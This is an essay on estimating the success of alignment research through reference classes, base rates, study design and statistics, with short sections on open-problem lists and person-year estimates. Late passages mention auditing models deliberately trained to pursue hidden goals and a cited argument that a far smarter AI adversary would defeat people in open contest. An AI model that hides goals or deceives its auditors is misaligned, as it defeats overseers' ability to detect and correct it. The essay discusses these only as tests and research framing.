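In the nineteenth century the logician John Venn imagined that living in Madeira harms nine Englishmen in ten but helps nine in ten people who have consumption. He asked what a doctor should tell John Smith, a consumptive Englishman. Both figures could be correct, but neither gives the proportion for consumptive Englishmen. *The Reference Class Problem Is Your Problem Too* (Hájek, 2007) describes the general problem, which is that a single case belongs to many classes and the same outcome can have a different probability in each.

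Like John Smith, interpretability research belongs to several reference classes. It is a young science, a safety measure for a new technology, and an attempt to explain how something that nobody designed part by part works. A critic could class it with the search for depression genes and a defender with molecular biology, and each might quote an accurate success rate for the class they chose.

Hájek argues that the reference class problem affects the other main accounts of probability as well as the one that defines probability as frequency, and that the basic notion is the probability of something *given* a description of the case. If he is right, there is no single chance that alignment research will succeed, so a careful study would name its reference classes and give results for several.

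The traditional advice is to use the narrowest class for which good figures exist. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* argues that statistical tools can greatly reduce the problem of choosing a class for someone who predicts many cases at once, but cannot solve it for an individual case. A funder with 300 grants could therefore hope for reasonably good predictions across the portfolio, while someone who asks whether alignment as a whole will succeed has only one case to predict.

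### The missing base rate

Philosophers have argued for decades over what the history of science proves. Magnus and Callender (2004), in *Realist Ennui and the Base Rate Fallacy*, offer an explanation of why they have made no progress. Optimists say that the success of today's best theories would be a miracle if the theories were not at least roughly true. Pessimists answer with Laudan's list of successful theories that later proved false. Laudan thought one could find six of these for every successful theory that has lasted, which would put the failure rate at six in seven.

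Magnus and Callender compare both arguments to a common mistake about medical tests. Suppose one person in 1,000 has a disease, and a test catches every case but also gives a positive result for 5% of healthy people. Of 1,000 people, about 51 will test positive, and only one of them will be ill. Anyone who concludes that a positive result means a 95% chance of illness has ignored the base rate, the share of people who have the disease. Similarly, the chance that a successful theory is true depends on what share of the candidate theories were true. Nobody knows that share, so each side can assume whatever base rate suits it.

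The alignment dispute has the same gap. Suppose that 90% of the programmes that eventually reach their target show steady early progress, and that 30% of the others do too. If half of all programmes reach their target, early progress raises a programme's chance from 50% to 75%. If only 2% do, it raises the chance from 2% to about 6%. Bob, the newcomer in Wentworth's story who stays because he has results, could be in either situation.

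Henderson (2017), in *The no miracles argument and the base rate fallacy*, replies that the base rate fallacy objection treats a theory as a random draw from a population, which the optimists' argument does not do. *The ‘No Miracles Argument’ Does Not Commit The Base Rate Fallacy* (2019) says that optimists are defending only a restricted group of well-established theories. A defender of tractable work could similarly say that only well-chosen subproblems count, but would have to explain how to recognise one before it succeeds. Magnus and Callender point out that mature sciences choose theories partly for their success, so a sample of those theories avoids the base rate fallacy only by introducing selection bias.

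They also doubt that anyone could count past theories neutrally, and ask how many theories of Newtonian mechanics there were. Even a random sample of past theories might not represent current ones, because the share of true theories may have changed. They recommend judging particular claims, such as that atoms exist, on the evidence for each. Soares's essay does something similar for alignment by considering the plans one by one.

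However, research programmes are easier to count than true theories. People can check whether a theory is true only by testing it further, but they can often check whether a programme did what its members said they would do. They could therefore find the base rate that is missing from the alignment dispute.

### Meehl's proposal

In 1992 the clinical psychologist Paul Meehl, in *Cliometric Metatheory*, proposed taking random samples of episodes from the history of science and analysing them statistically. Rules of scientific method hold only in general, so anyone can find examples to support any rule. Meehl had spent much of his career comparing doctors' and psychologists' judgments with simple formulas, and he thought historians faced the same difficulty as a clinician with too many case notes.

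Faust and Meehl (2002) point out in *Using Meta-Scientific Studies to Clarify or Resolve Questions* that if history offers tens of thousands of episodes, an approach that works 1% of the time will still supply hundreds of examples. When Faust was a graduate student, he explained an early version of this idea to the head of a philosophy department, who said that if Faust was right, "my life work has been a waste and I am out of business". Faust and Meehl disagreed because they thought case studies were still useful for suggesting hypotheses and for refuting claims that something never happens.

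Meehl advised beginners to avoid Newton, Darwin and Einstein and to sample middle-sized theories, such as those about the benzene ring or how tuberculosis spreads. They could pick these at random from standard textbooks and treatises. He would drop any of his own measures that turned out to have almost no correlation with the long-term survival of a dozen varied theories.

Drawing theories from textbooks would reintroduce survivorship bias, as it did in Mizrahi's sample from reference works, because failed theories such as the vortex atom would rarely be drawn. Faust and Meehl's later suggestion is better for this purpose. They proposed taking old grant proposals, having judges rate each one on many features, and comparing the ratings with what became of the research. The work is long finished, so nobody has to wait for the outcome. One objection is that archives contain only funded proposals.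 Faust and Meehl answer that one agency often funds a proposal unchanged after another has rejected it, so using several agencies brings in some of the rejected work.

### A protocol

A study of subproblem work would begin by deciding what counts as one research programme. It could be a single grant, one laboratory's agenda or everybody who shares an approach, so work on the vortex atom could count as one failure or more than a dozen. One workable rule is to count any group that states a target in writing and spends at least three years on it. This definition is partly arbitrary, so the researchers should repeat the analysis with a second definition and publish both results.

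They would then draw programmes at random from documents written before the outcomes were known, such as an agency's complete list of awards for 1985 or a society's list of open problems. If funders prefer work with visible progress, as in Wentworth's selection model, grant archives will contain few head-on attempts, and those few may be unusually good. Fellowship applications and doctoral theses would help fill this gap, though some attempts leave no document.

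Next, someone other than the coders removes names and any mention of later events from the material. The coders then classify each programme as subproblem work or a head-on attempt, using only statements from the time. They look for what the members considered the main difficulty and whether they planned to work on it directly. Coders also need an "unclear" category for cases like MIRI's early agenda, whose members studied simplified problems that they believed contained the core difficulty. A programme keeps its first label even if it changes course, much as analysts of a drug trial count patients in the group they were first assigned to. Otherwise every head-on attempt that gave up and turned to something easier would count as a subproblem programme.

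Coders should also rate separate features instead of giving only an overall verdict. Faust and Meehl describe a 1972 study by Hillel Einhorn in which doctors examined biopsy slides from patients with a fatal disease. The doctors' overall ratings of severity had no relation to how long the patients lived. But some of the individual features they rated predicted survival, and a statistical formula combining those features was modestly accurate.

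A second team scores the outcomes. These coders see the original target and the final results, but not the first team's label, and nobody tells them what the study is testing. They record whether the programme reached its target, reached part of it, showed that the target was impossible, or did none of these, using the test that separates a discovery from relabelling. Some coders will recognise famous cases anyway, so the researchers can ask which ones they recognised and check whether the result changes without those programmes.

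Some programmes will still be running, so their outcomes are not yet known. Statisticians call such cases censored, and the right way to handle them is to use the years with data. Finally, the researchers should publish their rules and planned analysis before scoring begins.

### What sixty programmes could show

Suppose a study follows 60 programmes to the end and six reach their target. The observed success rate is 10%, with a 95% interval of about 5% to 20%. A funder might make very different decisions if the true rate were 5% than if it were 20%.

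Suppose instead that some of the 60 programmes are recent. Three reached their target in their first ten years. The other 57 did not, and 27 of those began only ten years ago, so their second decade is unknown. The remaining 30 have had twenty years, and three of them reached their target in the second decade. The chance of missing the target in the first decade is 57/60, or 95%, and the chance of then missing it in the second is 27/30, or 90%. Multiplying these gives an 85.5% chance of missing it in both, so about 14.5% of programmes succeed within twenty years. Counting the 27 recent programmes as failures would give 10% (6/60), and leaving them out would give 18% (6/33). A programme that closed before reaching its target stays in the calculation as one that missed it. The method assumes that recent programmes have the same prospects as older ones.

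Comparing two kinds of programme takes far more cases than estimating one rate. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the true success rates, the number of programmes needed in each group is approximately

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 7.85 gives the study 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. For rates of 5% and 10%, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.1375 / 0.0025, or about 430.

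| True success rates | Programmes needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 1% and 2% | about 2,300 |
| 5% and 10% | about 430 |
| 10% and 20% | about 200 |
| 5% and 20% | about 75 |

With only 60 programmes in each group, a study would have less than one chance in five of detecting that one approach succeeds twice as often as the other, at 10% rather than 5%. Collecting more subproblem programmes would not fully make up for a shortage of head-on attempts. Even if we knew that subproblem work succeeds exactly 5% of the time, it would take nearly 200 head-on attempts to show that they succeed 10% of the time.

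Coding mistakes increase the required sample size further. If one programme in five is in the wrong group, true success rates of 5% and 10% will look like 6% and 9%, and the study will need about 1,200 programmes in each group. Programmes in the same field also tend to succeed or fail together because they share tools and theories. A study that takes ten programmes from each field may need nearly twice as many programmes in total, even if outcomes within a field are fairly weakly correlated.

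The simplest version is feasible, though. If each programme takes four days of reading, two to classify it and two to determine its outcome, 860 programmes would take about 15 person-years.

Small differences in success rates can justify the work of building a fair reference class. Five independent attempts have a 23% chance of at least one success if each succeeds 5% of the time, compared with 10% if each succeeds 2% of the time. If a project needs all five steps to work, a method with a 5% success rate at each step is almost 100 times as likely to finish as one with a 2% rate.

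### Harder targets and easier methods

The most serious objection is that people may turn to subproblems *because* their target is hard. Subproblem work would then have a poor record for the same reason that intensive care units have a high death rate: they treat the sickest patients. The invented figures below show how badly this could mislead a study.

| | Head-on attempts that succeed | Subproblem programmes that succeed |
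|---|---|---|
| Moderately hard targets | 80 of 400 (20%) | 25 of 100 (25%) |
| Very hard targets | 2 of 100 (2%) | 16 of 400 (4%) |
| All targets | 82 of 500 (16.4%) | 41 of 500 (8.2%) |

Subproblem work is better for both kinds of target, but it seems half as good when the figures are combined. Using the formula for sample sizes doesn't prevent this error, because a larger study would only make researchers more confident in the wrong answer.

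Comparing programmes that had the same target partly controls for difficulty. If ten groups tried to find the cause of one disease, and four worked on it directly while six took a simplified version, the disease was equally hard for all ten. Repeating this for many targets would remove most of the confounding, but the study could use only targets that people had approached in both ways. If too few targets qualify, coders could rate difficulty from what contemporaries wrote rather than from today's opinions, because a solved problem looks easier than it was.

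Attempts differ in who makes them as well as in what they target. If Wentworth is right that seeing a way into the hard problems takes unusual technical skill, head-on attempts may attract stronger researchers, and the success rate of those attempts would overstate what an average newcomer could achieve with the same approach. Faust and Meehl suggest that a researcher's past success may be a strong predictor of future success, so the study should at least record each researcher's past success.

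Changes in funding rules could provide better evidence. If an agency suddenly began to demand results within two years, some groups would move to subproblems for reasons unrelated to their target or their ability. A historian would need to find several such changes that each affected the choice of method but little else. A demand for quick results might not qualify, because it could also cause a group to lose its best people.

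### Classes that are too small or too different

A reference class of programmes that closely resemble alignment research will be tiny. It might include only programmes that tried to make a powerful new technology safe, against a deadline, when the technology might resist. If there were four of these and one succeeded, the success rate would be 25%, with a 95% interval from about 5% to 70%.

A statistician would usually combine the narrow class with a broader one. If broader programmes succeed 10% of the time, one could count that rate as 20 observed programmes, two of them successful. Adding the four close cases, one of them successful, gives three successes in 24, or 12.5%. The number 20 reflects a judgment about how much the broader class resembles alignment. A critic who sees little resemblance might use five, which would raise the estimate to about 17%. Stating the weight at least shows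 readers where the disagreement lies.

Alignment may also have a deadline that most sciences lack. Physicists could spend thirty years on the vortex atom without endangering anyone. A reference class for alignment should therefore report the share of programmes that succeeded within a given time, a figure that defenders who cite Copernicus don't have. In the example with recent programmes, 5% had succeeded after ten years and 14.5% after twenty. Someone who expects dangerous systems in ten years should use the 5% figure.

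Researchers may be unable to study the systems they are worried about until it is too late, and this is harder to allow for in a reference class. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?*, a 2026 post on an alignment forum, argues that people would lose an open contest with something far smarter than they are, so control has to be in place before such an adversary exists. Some past engineers also had to get things right before they could try them. The builders of the Viking landers, for example, could test parachutes high above the Earth but could not practise a landing on Mars. Both landers worked in 1976. However, NASA could have sent others if they had failed, and the engineers had no adversary trying to deceive them.

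The right reference class for alignment research depends on how closely today's language models resemble the systems of concern. If they are early versions of those systems, alignment belongs with technologies whose builders learned from prototypes. If a sharp left turn separates the two, it belongs with the few projects that had no useful prototype. We can use a historical sample to estimate a rate for each class, but not to determine which class alignment belongs in.

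### Hilbert's list and the Clay problems

Lists of open problems seem to avoid much of this work, because somebody wrote down the targets on a known date. David Hilbert published 23 problems after a lecture in 1900. The Clay Mathematics Institute announced seven in 2000 and offered $1 million for solving each.

Naru News' *What are the Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) describes the status of the Clay problems as of 21 November 2026. The Clay Mathematics Institute had accepted the Poincaré conjecture as solved and awarded the prize in 2010. Mathematicians were still checking an announced solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which is about how water and air flow. P versus NP, the Hodge conjecture, the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture and the Yang–Mills problem remained open.

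The seventh, the Riemann hypothesis, describes a pattern in the distribution of prime numbers. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved it with the company's AI model Claude and announced the proof on 20 November, as Yates (2026) reported that day in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*. Alpöge wrote the proof in Lean, a program that checks every step. The communities behind Lean and its mathematical library confirmed both the statement and the proof the next day, Faisal (2026) reports in *Mathematicians Certify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof*.

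Two of the seven problems have been solved in 26 years, or three if the Navier–Stokes solution holds up. Two of seven is a rate of 29%, with a 95% interval from about 8% to 64%. At the start of 2026 the rate was 14%.

Even here, the result depends on what counts as solved. AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic* (2026) reports that the institute is withholding the prize for now because its rules require mathematicians to understand the proof and broadly accept it. Although Grigori Perelman posted his proof of the Poincaré conjecture in 2002, a 2008 study that used the prize as its measure would have scored that problem as unsolved. The new proof settles whether the Riemann hypothesis is true, but understanding why may have to wait until people digest it.

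Hilbert's problems are harder to score. On a common count from before 2026, mathematicians generally accepted solutions to about nine of the 23. About nine more had partial or disputed solutions, three were open, and two were too vague to have a clear solution. Hilbert accepted proofs of impossibility as solutions, so his tenth problem counts as solved. He had asked for a method of deciding whether any equation of a certain kind has whole-number solutions, and in 1970 Yuri Matiyasevich completed a proof that no such method exists. The Riemann hypothesis was only part of Hilbert's eighth problem, which also included Goldbach's conjecture, so Alpöge's proof does not settle the whole problem. A study that combined the two lists would also have to count the hypothesis only once.

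Both lists count solved problems, but the alignment dispute requires a count of how many research programmes succeeded. Mathematicians worked on the Riemann hypothesis for 167 years, and a count by problem now records one success. A count by programme would also include a great many failures. To compare methods, someone would have to find and classify the attempts on each problem. The lists are a good starting point for this because every attempt on a given problem had the same target.

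The 2026 proof also raises doubts about using older rates. By the end of 2025, the hypothesis had gone 166 years without a proof. Laplace's rule of succession, which adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, gives a 1 in 168 chance, or 0.6%, of a proof the following year. One surprise does not refute a forecast of 0.6%, but the rule assumes that the chance is the same every year, and mathematicians in 2026 could work with capable AI, which earlier ones lacked. Researchers should therefore report programmes that used capable AI separately from the rest, although there are still few of them.

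AI may also help some kinds of research much more than others. Lean can check a proof without anyone having to trust its author, so an AI system can try many ideas and find out which work. No comparable program can check that a system more capable than people will behave as intended. So the success rate for mathematical problems could rise sharply while the rate for alignment hardly changes.

### Measuring the problem in person-years

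*How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* instead compares projects by how much work they needed. It starts with a diagram by Chris Olah of Anthropic, who placed the possible difficulty of alignment on a scale from "trivial" through the steam engine, the Apollo moon programme and P versus NP to "impossible". P versus NP asks whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. The post puts numbers on the scale using rough estimates from AI models, mainly Anthropic's Claude Opus, of how much work people had done on each project.

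| Project | Estimated person-years of work | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Safety of steam engines | 15,000 to 30,000 | About 1700 to 1900 |
| Rocketry up to the end of Apollo | 3.3 to 3.7 million | 1903 to 1972 |
| P versus NP, so far | 3,000 to 6,000 | Since 1971 |
| AI safety and alignment, so far | 3,600 to 27,000 | 2001 to 2026 |

The author then compares how far the finished projects had got after similar amounts of work. Steam engine safety had received about 10,000 person-years, the middle of the range for alignment, by the 1880s, when it was nearly done. Rocketry had received as much by about 1950, when engineers in America were still working from captured German V-2s. The author thinks alignment is less advanced than steam engine safety was at that point and somewhat more advanced than rocketry was, and concludes that it is probably harder than steam engine safety and easier than Apollo.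 The author guesses that 10% to 20% of the work is done and that, at present rates, the field will very likely not finish in time.

Measuring effort accounts for the number of people who tried, and it forces the author to give ranges that others can dispute. Combining the ranges gives a total of between 18,000 person-years (if 3,600 is 20% of the work) and 270,000 (if 27,000 is 10%). The lower figure is within the estimate for steam engines, and the upper one is less than a tenth of the estimate for rocketry.

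The comparison with steam engines depends heavily on what counts as work on the problem. Boiler inspectors account for 10,000 to 20,000 of the person-years, and they mostly applied methods that others had developed. Excluding them, inventing the safety devices, developing thermodynamics and writing the engineering codes took roughly 2,600 to 9,500 person-years. By that measure, alignment may already have used more research effort than steam engine safety did, which would make alignment look considerably harder. The estimates for alignment are also uncertain. One of Claude's ranges was 5,300 to 8,700 person-years and one of ChatGPT's was 12,000 to 26,000, and the author could not find a clear reason for the gap.

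Survivorship bias affects the method too. Both projects used as yardsticks succeeded, so the method shows how long a problem takes if people solve it. A fair set would include projects that stalled after a similar amount of effort, and the most useful comparison would be how those looked at 10,000 person-years. Anyone who judges that alignment is further along than rocketry was in 1950 also does so without knowing what a finished solution would look like, whereas a historian of rocketry knows which parts the moon landing needed.

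The post's author recognises that effort alone does not measure difficulty. P versus NP has taken no more work than steam engine safety, but nobody thinks it is equally easy. The author therefore treats the upper part of Olah's scale as a measure of how much a problem needs a new way of thinking, which more money and staff do not guarantee. The author says it is easier to place alignment there if you believe that much current work will not carry over to superintelligent systems, and that success requires some abstract advance on which few people or none are working. This view is very close to the streetlight critique. The author doubts it, because safety in most fields, such as aviation, comes from many layers of precautions. Counting person-years does not settle which of these classes alignment belongs to.

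### Writing the targets down now

Historians in 2045 will find it easier to study today's alignment research if researchers say now what they are trying to achieve. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, set a prominent target for interpretability in April 2025, when he wrote that the company aimed to reach the point by 2027 where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems". He gave a date and a result that matters, but he did not specify what counts as a problem, how often a method must work to be reliable, or who will decide. In 2028, a defender and a critic could therefore disagree in good faith about whether Anthropic had succeeded.

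A more exact version might be that by the end of 2027, auditors will examine 20 models, ten of which another team has trained to pursue a hidden goal. The auditors must identify at least eight of the ten goals and raise no more than one false alarm. Such tests are feasible, since in 2025 researchers at Anthropic gave four teams a model with a hidden objective and three found it.

A method that passes this test might still fail on a system that is more capable than its auditors and is trying to hide something. Researchers should therefore also record, as Ngo proposed, which part of their work addresses the hard core. If they think that success on today's models will carry over to much more capable ones, they can explain why, say what finding would change their minds, and give a probability. Leo Gao's remark that interpretability might be the thing that works or might be a dead end would be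 much more useful to a later historian if it included a probability.

It would help if a critic also signed the same statement. Someone who believes that interpretability is streetlighting could write down, before anyone knows whether researchers will get it, the result that would count as progress on the real problem. If the two sides cannot agree on one criterion, they can record two, and later coders could score the work against both.

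Large heart disease trials suggest how much difference a written target can make. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin (2015) examined trials funded by the same US institute that sponsored CAST. Of 30 trials published before 2000, 17 reported a significant benefit on their main outcome. Around that year, researchers began to register their main outcome publicly in advance, and only two of the 25 trials published afterwards reported a benefit. Other things may have changed, but Kaplan and Irvin thought registration was a likely cause because it stops researchers from choosing the most flattering outcome at the end.

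Alignment researchers have little reason to state a precise target if others don't, because it makes failure easier to see and a rival with a vague target may look more successful. Funders could remove that disadvantage by asking every applicant for a one-page statement of the target, test, deadline and forecast. They would need to publish the statement when they award the grant and keep it public even if the programme closes.
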